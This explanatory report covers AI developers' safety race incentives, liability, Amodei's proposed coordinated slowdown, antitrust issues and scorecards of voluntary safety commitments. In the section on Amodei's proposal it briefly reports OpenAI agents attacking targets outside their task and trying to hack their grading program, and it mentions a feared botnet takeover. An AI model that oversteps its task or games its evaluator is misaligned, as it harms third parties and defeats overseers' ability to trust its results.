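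Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which grows with the number of teams and with enmity and shrinks as skill matters more.

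Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give when *µ* is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
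| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages are useful for comparing conditions, not as forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of *µ* or *e*. More rivals make the race more dangerous in every column here, and so does more enmity. Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities also adds danger. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, so it drops most of its precautions when a rival is close behind and keeps more of them as its lead grows.

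Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When *µ* and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if they know both capabilities, 78% if each knows only its own, and 50% if they know neither.

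The result on information is not a good argument against safety disclosures, because it concerns what teams know about each other's capability, which AI companies already advertise through test scores and product launches. The model leaves out what rivals could do if they knew about each other's precautions, such as agreeing to be careful as long as the others are. Armstrong and his co-authors themselves noted that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements.

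The model also has a single finish line, no customers who pay for safety and no courts. It includes no bystanders, so the danger comes only from the competition.

### A two-company example

A smaller example makes it possible to add penalties and damages. All the numbers are invented. Two companies race, and the first to finish wins 100. A disaster costs each company 50 and cancels the prize.

- **Both are careful.** Each wins half the time, and disaster has a 2% chance. Each expects 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 50 = 49 − 1 = 48.
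- **One cuts corners.** It wins 80% of the time, and disaster has a 10% chance. It expects 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 72 − 5 = 67. The careful company expects 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 18 − 5 = 13.
- **Both cut corners.** Each wins half the time, and disaster has a 20% chance. Each expects 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 40 − 10 = 30.

| | Company B is careful | Company B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
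| **Company A is careful** | A 48, B 48 | A 13, B 67 |
| **Company A cuts corners** | A 67, B 13 | A 30, B 30 |

A gains 19 by cutting corners if B is careful (67 instead of 48) and 17 if B cuts corners too (30 instead of 13). A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both end up with 30 although both would prefer 48, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma. The table also leaves out losses to the public. If a disaster cost the public 1,000, the public's expected loss would rise from 20 when both companies are careful to 200 when neither is.

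A penalty for cutting corners can reverse the choice. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty times the chance of getting caught. If it is above 19, a company does better by being careful whatever its rival does. If it is between 17 and 19, a company does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one of them would still cut corners. If a regulator catches one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 76 to make being careful the better choice whatever the rival does.

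Increasing each company's own loss from a disaster, *D*, also works, but *D* has to be very large. If its rival is careful, a company expects 49 − 0.02*D* from being careful and 72 − 0.1*D* from being careless. The two are equal when 0.08*D* = 23, so being careful is better only if *D* exceeds 287.5, almost six times the original loss and nearly three times the prize. If the rival is careless, 220 would be enough.

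These results depend heavily on how much speed a company gains by cutting corners. If doing so raised its chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, it would expect 0.9 × 0.55 × 100 − 5 = 44.5, less than the 48 it gets by being careful. With the other numbers unchanged, a company has no incentive to cut corners if doing so gives it less than about a 59% chance of winning. How much time real safety work takes is therefore central to the argument, and companies publish little about it.

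Racing repeatedly can also give companies a reason to be careful. Suppose the companies compete over a series of models, can see whether the other was careful, and permanently stop being careful once either of them cheats. A company that cheats then gains an extra 19 in one race but loses 18 in every later one. With these numbers, a promise to be careful can hold if the chance of another race after each one is above about 51%. Companies that expect to release new models for decades can meet that condition, but those that expect one model to decide the contest, for example because it can build its own successors, may not.

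### Commercial reasons to be careful

Mark Zuckerberg thinks the market already supplies much of the missing incentive to spend on safety. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote in September 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). His example was Meta's Muse agent, which Meta held back for several months over safety and security without asking rivals to do the same, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Training from human feedback also supports his view, since it began partly as safety research and made ChatGPT a better product.

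Customers pay for reliability, but reliability covers only some of the risks. A model that does exactly what its user asks can still help that user attack somebody else. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own development work, when no customer was using the models. Some customers may also leave a cautious company. Mills (2026) notes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that the leading developers have to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These can be cheaper to run, and some people consider them safer.

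Liability raises the company's own loss, the *D* in the example. Zuckerberg wrote that AI companies face "significant liability" for harm, and Mills reports that Trump and others also point to possible civil or criminal liability. There is some evidence that lawsuits change companies' behaviour. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. A year later, with more suits pending, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. OpenAI announced parental controls soon after the parents of a 16-year-old filed a similar suit over ChatGPT in August 2025. Both companies were also under pressure from lawmakers and the press at the time, so the suits may not have been the only cause.

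Those cases involved a known victim and a known product, but it would be much harder to prove who caused an epidemic or a wave of hacking. Bankruptcy also limits how much a company can lose, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters. In the two-company example, courts would have to add 237.5 in damages to raise the loss from 50 to 287.5. A company worth 150 could not pay all of that, so it would have no reason to consider the part it could not pay.

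Insurers could reward caution long before any accident by charging yearly premiums for remote risks and lowering them for companies with better safeguards. To do this, they must first estimate the risk, which they have found hard. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An exclusion leaves a company to bear more of its own losses, but it does not reward safer developers with lower premiums. Insurance has less evidence behind it than the other commercial pressures.

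Staff have more influence than in most industries, because few people can do frontier research and rivals will hire them. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024, publicly criticized the company's priorities, and joined Anthropic the same month. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. Concern is therefore widespread, but the signatories addressed a government rather than their employers. They said each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which fits the race model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, told Mills that he has since given talks to current employees and that the companies are continuously discussing internally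 whether to stop, but most of the people in that discussion are still building models.

A company can benefit when customers and officials regard it as careful. Anthropic has built much of its public identity on this. Amodei calls the aim a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as they do on price or quality. But outsiders can reward only the safety they can see, and a company that publishes an embarrassing test result may look worse than one that never ran the test. One company's accident can also damage trust in all of them. That gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful, but it also prevents a careful company from getting the full benefit of its own good record.

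These pressures compete with developers' need to earn a return on very large investments. Investors and companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that Mills cites. She also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, which they can justify only by steadily releasing better models.

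### Amodei's call to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because in the Hugging Face incident a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

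His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support to be legal.
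3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the most feasible global step would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought joint testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on models that improve themselves would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

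Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed that day. Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

Zuckerberg did not join them. He wrote that every developer has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and that companies should use most of their compute to serve people instead of racing towards self-improving AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". All of these positions suit their holders' businesses. A slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips, and a limit on progress would help whoever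 is ahead when it begins. These interests don't settle who is right, but they are a reason to look for evidence beyond what executives say.

Trump rejected the calls for regulation and suggested that efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy". His administration also wanted to stay ahead of China, and none of the American companies could bring China into an agreement. The accord he and six companies signed on 29 September included an outside auditor, similar to Amodei's first step, but did not limit the pace of development.

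### Competition law

American antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own but restricts agreements between competitors to do so. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to slow progress and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their main evidence of a deal is the same-day replies to Amodei, and they see the employees' July statement as an early sign of one. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. A central dispute is likely to be whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

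Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Others were hostile, including Josh Hawley, a Republican, who said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and permission to agree on limits. Critics outside government agreed with him, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. When companies later sought a broad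 exemption for a coordinated slowdown, the administration described it as "moat-digging", business slang for keeping new competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Specialists mostly think companies can do a good deal of joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues this in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a Justice Department letter stating whether it would challenge a particular plan. One noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competitors.

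An agreement between companies to slow down is more legally doubtful than one on a shared test or standard. One of the Chamber's experts cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept public safety as a defence for suppressing competition. Courts could reject the same defence from companies that agreed to release better models more slowly, however good their reasons. A limit imposed by law would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

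### Companies that slowed down anyway

Anthropic delayed Mythos, Meta delayed Muse, and OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, although in the simplest version of the model no company slows down alone. ABC News also reports that OpenAI put off its share offering for the year while it continued its safety work.

The delay of Mythos is compatible with the race model if Anthropic thought it was well ahead, since a company with a long lead gives up little by being careful. Meta delayed a product release but could keep training better models in the meantime. OpenAI's pause is harder to explain, because it stopped some training while strong rivals carried on. The most likely explanation is that the break-in left OpenAI with much more to lose from a second public failure, just as a larger *D* makes caution the better choice in the two-company example. If so, commercial pressure did lead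 OpenAI to be more careful, but only after an accident.

The companies' offers fit the model better than their delays do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 it would pause development only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That is how a company would reason if it preferred 48 to 30 but feared ending up with 13. Amodei's plan follows the same logic. Without waiting for others, Anthropic adopted the step that requires it to give up some privacy and staff time, but it made the step that could lose it the lead depend on them.

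The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not think the June offer was a genuine call to slow down, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that it came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares. A company gives up nothing by making a conditional offer as long as the condition is out of reach. Embedded evaluators would make the offer a little more credible, because rivals could not match a pause they had no way to observe.

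## How many of the promises have been kept?

The 2023 White House commitments have no official monitoring, so researchers and campaigners have done most of the checking. In the most detailed check, the 16 signatories had published evidence for about half of what they promised. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, 12 have published a safety framework. Both figures come almost entirely from the companies' own documents, so they are better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do.

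### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment. They took the wording of each indicator from the commitments. For example, in the item on social risks, the companies promised to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, and each of these promises became a separate indicator. Applying the 30 indicators to 16 companies required 480 decisions.

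A company received a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Wang and colleagues searched by hand and with an AI search tool, stopped at 31 December 2024, and ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis. Two of them scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Two people scoring at random would agree about half the time, so the wording of the promises left a lot of room for judgement.

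If the search found no evidence, the company scored zero. Apart from the item on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, so some may have scored zero for work they did but did not disclose. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought it fair to judge these public promises on public evidence and pointed out that each company could control its score by deciding what to disclose.

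The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. The published abstract gives the average as 54%, and an earlier version gives 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap. The companies' lines of business probably matter more. The September group included Palantir and Salesforce, which had less reason than OpenAI to red-team or secure a frontier model of their own. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also scored much higher than the rest, 74.4% against 40.7%, but this is nearly the same comparison, because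 the July group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 36.7%.

Scores also varied widely between commitments. The promise to mark AI content scored highest, at 92.2%, but half of the companies received full marks because they made no audio or image models and the promise did not apply to them. Without the four indicators on marking content, the overall average falls to about 47%. In the longer version of the study, public reporting averaged 64%, research on social risks 55% and information sharing 53%. Red-teaming and public benefit each averaged 35%, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws 34%.

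Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The published results section gives the average as 22.9%, which matches a table in the longer version where Palantir has a perfect score, but the text of both versions lists Palantir among the zeros, which makes the average 17%. Companies also have the best excuse for silence on this commitment, since a detailed account of how they guard their weights could help a thief. But at least one company met each indicator, so some disclosure is evidently possible. Meta's zero is a special case, because Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time and had only unreleased ones to protect.

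### The AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers more kinds of behaviour, but it grades companies against the reviewers' standards, not the companies' own promises. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, and sent it to seven outside experts. The experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best and could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades and did not disclose who gave each one.

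The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. It organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. It publishes the index partly to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The index's panel includes academics such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, as well as Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation.

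| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
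| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen and Meta's had risen. Some of the change may come from two new indicators, on serious incidents and on military use.

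The main finding on promises was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Only five companies in the index had published a safety framework, including these four.

A company can get a poor grade without having broken a promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. None of the voluntary texts requires a company to have a credible plan for controlling AI far more capable than people, which is much of what the experts graded under existential safety.

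The institute's politics affect the index in a few places. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. The first seems to have little effect, since Z.ai's chief executive was the only leader of the nine companies to sign, and Z.ai still got a D for information sharing. Disagreement among the seven reviewers, who had different priorities, could matter more. Some might have given OpenAI a C and others a B, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

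### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 named a document and a date, so outsiders can check it more easily than anything on the White House list. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 the 20 signatories, including four that joined after the summit in Seoul, stood as follows:

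- **Framework published by March 2025:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and OpenAI.
- **Draft in February 2025, final version that August:** xAI.
- **A related document, but no framework for severe risks:** IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- **Nothing:** 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

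Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Naver and Magic had all published safety policies by the end of 2024. Most of the others published theirs in the days around the Paris summit, and METR counted twelve companies with policies in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Any of the twelve that missed the deadline did so by a few weeks at most. METR still counted twelve in December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found in mid-2026 that Mistral and Z.ai had published nothing. Companies that had not published by March 2025 seem to have felt little pressure to do so afterward.

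*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that all three Chinese signatories are among those that have not published a framework, but so are companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, since it has signed a European code under which companies submit one to regulators, but in Seoul it promised to publish one.

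Some of the published frameworks also leave out the risk thresholds or the promise to stop that the Seoul text described. In the December 2025 edition, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks contained all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had put the core of the promise into writing, and the Future of Life Institute later described the pause pledges of four of those six as weakened or void.

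Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the same twelve documents much more critically in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, and used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, usually because it used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. The scale is very demanding, but a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores can't all come from asking for things that no AI company does.

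### How companies revise their promises

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the closest thing to a 2026 scorecard of conduct. It examines how openly companies explain changes to their frameworks, as the Seoul signatories agreed to do. Zhu collected every available version of the twelve companies' frameworks and whatever each company had published about its revisions. He traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions and asked whether each important change made the commitment stronger or weaker, and whether someone who read only the company's account could have known about it.

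Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their accounts, the companies failed to identify 64% of the important changes clearly enough for a reader to know which commitment had changed and in which direction. That figure drops to 30% if mentioning the general subject counts as disclosure. Under the stricter test, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

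Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every change for each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, so Zhu treated those revisions as fully disclosed. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, which is a possible conflict of interest because the study includes Anthropic. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the decisions, and many of his corrections made the companies look more open. When he ran the AI coding three more times, the runs agreed closely on which changes mattered but less well on whether a company had announced them. The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 64%. The study also doesn't measure whether companies followed the rules in force at the time, so a company that weakened a promise on paper could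 still have improved its testing.

### Disclosure, vague wording and the missing comparison

Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 80%, Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, and the Future of Life Institute gave it a C+. The scores are compatible because each group assessed something different. Wang and colleagues looked for any public evidence of a promised action, Stelling and colleagues checked whether a document met the standards of older industries, and the Future of Life Institute had a panel of experts judge the company's overall conduct. None of the scores should be quoted as the share of promises Anthropic has kept. The rankings agree more closely than the scores, with Anthropic at or near the top each time, but all three may be biased in favour of companies that publish a lot.

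None of these researchers could look inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute says that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights because they disclose so little about it. A company that tests its models poorly and publishes two hundred pages would score higher on most of these measures than one that tests thoroughly and publishes two. Public evidence is still useful, because critics and former employees can dispute a company's description of a specific test.

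Vague wording also makes it hard to judge whether a company has kept a promise, such as the one to protect children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for that promise because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. They deliberately credited any constructive step, which raises scores, but they also counted silence as failure, which lowers them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

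Even the Seoul promise, which specified a document and a date, left room for disagreement about content. Days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral among them, although METR counts Meta and xAI as having published a framework.

It is also hard to know what the companies would have done without the promises. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it committed to such reports, so its good score on public reporting may owe little to its White House commitment. The Seoul deadline is better evidence that promises affect what companies do. The number of published frameworks rose from about five to twelve around the Paris summit, and it is hard to think of another reason so many companies would have finished in the same few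 weeks. Upcoming European rules may have helped, but they did not require a framework by that date.

### What the companies say

Companies generally rate themselves more highly than the researchers do. At least eight White House signatories published accounts of their progress, and Wang and colleagues disputed some of the claims. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting and gave credit for information sharing only when a company shared something not already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme to show that it had met the commitment on outside reports of flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken.

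Journalists and researchers had to ask the companies for further information. Six of the seven original signatories answered questions from MIT Technology Review in 2024, and their answers showed more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon that December to ask for a statement on its progress. Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index returned the 2026 survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Anthropic answered that most of the policies and safeguards in its framework were fully in operation. Some of OpenAI's answers were less favorable. According to the index, it has no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. Wang and colleagues had nevertheless given it full marks for information sharing because of its testing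 agreement with the US government.

Supporters of the commitments also argue that a strict pass-or-fail count misses their purpose. Several people told Transformer, for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that the promises were a good first step because companies could adopt them faster than Congress could pass a law, and because policymakers could see possible rules in action before writing them. The Seoul frameworks fit this argument fairly well, since lawmakers in California and the European Union later built requirements around similar documents. The argument is a good defence of making the promises, but it does not excuse the eight signatories that never published a framework.

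### Were the cheap promises kept most?

The pattern largely holds. It is clearest within single commitments, where readers can compare an easier part with a harder one using the full score tables in the longer version of the White House study.

| Commitment | Easier part | Companies with evidence | Harder part | Companies with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Describe what the model can do | 16 of 16 | Report safety evaluations | 5 of 16 |
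| Information sharing | Join a forum | 16 of 16 | Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |
| Research on social risks | Do some AI safety research | 12 of 16 | Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 |
| Red-teaming | Use outside testers | 8 of 16 | Test for every risk on the list | 2 of 16 |

When a company describes what its model can do, it is also advertising the model. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum through the same government-run consortium, which required little of them. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering safety teams, which required showing that they gave a named team adequate resources or the authority to act. This indicator is the one most closely related to how much companies spend, and its score is among the lowest in the study. Neither the 30 White House indicators nor the 37 in the AI Safety Index include a company's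 own safety budget or the share of its compute that goes to safety.

Cost doesn't fully explain which promises were kept. Prizes for people who find flaws in an AI system are inexpensive for these companies, which also have good reason to advertise them, yet half of the companies scored zero on that commitment. None of the 16 got the point for helping citizens understand AI, though Microsoft could easily afford to do so. Some expensive work, such as protecting model weights, may also score badly because it is secret. The Seoul record is more consistent with the cost explanation. Twelve companies wrote a document, but only six included thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment, which could one day require them to give up a product.

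## What happens when a promise becomes costly to keep?

Leading developers have sometimes accepted delays of a few weeks to follow their own safety rules. They have not kept up promises that required larger or open-ended sacrifices. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to one line of safety research, but it never showed that it delivered it. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its general commitment to stop if its safeguards were not ready. Companies have a mixed record on smaller promises. Several published system cards weeks late, while OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, much as its safety framework required.

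### OpenAI's 20% compute promise

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI aimed to do this within four years and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Later purchases would not increase the team's allotment, and OpenAI did not say how it would spread the compute over the four years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had secured 100 units and gave the team five a year. If the company used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use annually, the team's share would fall from 10% in the first year to 1.25% in the fourth, even though OpenAI would have kept its promise in full.

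ChatGPT was growing fast, and the team had to compete with product launches and new model training for scarce chips. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never came close to getting its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. After resigning that month, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

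OpenAI said it was integrating the work into its wider research. Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" on safety and was committed to doing it. Neither statement addressed the 20%. The evidence that OpenAI broke the promise comes from insiders, but OpenAI could have answered them by publishing a single figure and did not. In principle, it still has until July 2027 to give the compute to other safety researchers.

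John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, took over the alignment research, then left for Anthropic in August 2024. OpenAI also created a Safety and Security Committee on its board, which adds oversight but no compute. In August 2026 the company wrote that it was continuing to "invest aggressively in alignment research", again without giving an amount. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks, but notes that OpenAI says the team remains.

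### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that reached a capability threshold needed the next level of safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic, in the policy itself, called it a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

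The policy was first seriously tested in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore released the model with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security part of that standard. It no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders, whereas before it had been exempt only for the most sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that misuse was more likely to come from many users getting around the filters than from a stolen model. That is plausible, but because the change came so soon before the release, nobody can know whether Anthropic would have delayed the model to meet the earlier standard.

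Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the general duty to halt training and deployment whenever Anthropic could not keep the risk from its own models acceptably low. It replaced that duty with narrower ones that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready and a careless rival is close | Pause, unless Anthropic used a clause that let it lower its safeguards | No duty to delay |
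| Safeguards are not ready and Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until they are ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Safeguards are weaker than those of rivals that all have strong ones | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic at least matches those rivals |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | No specific duty | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

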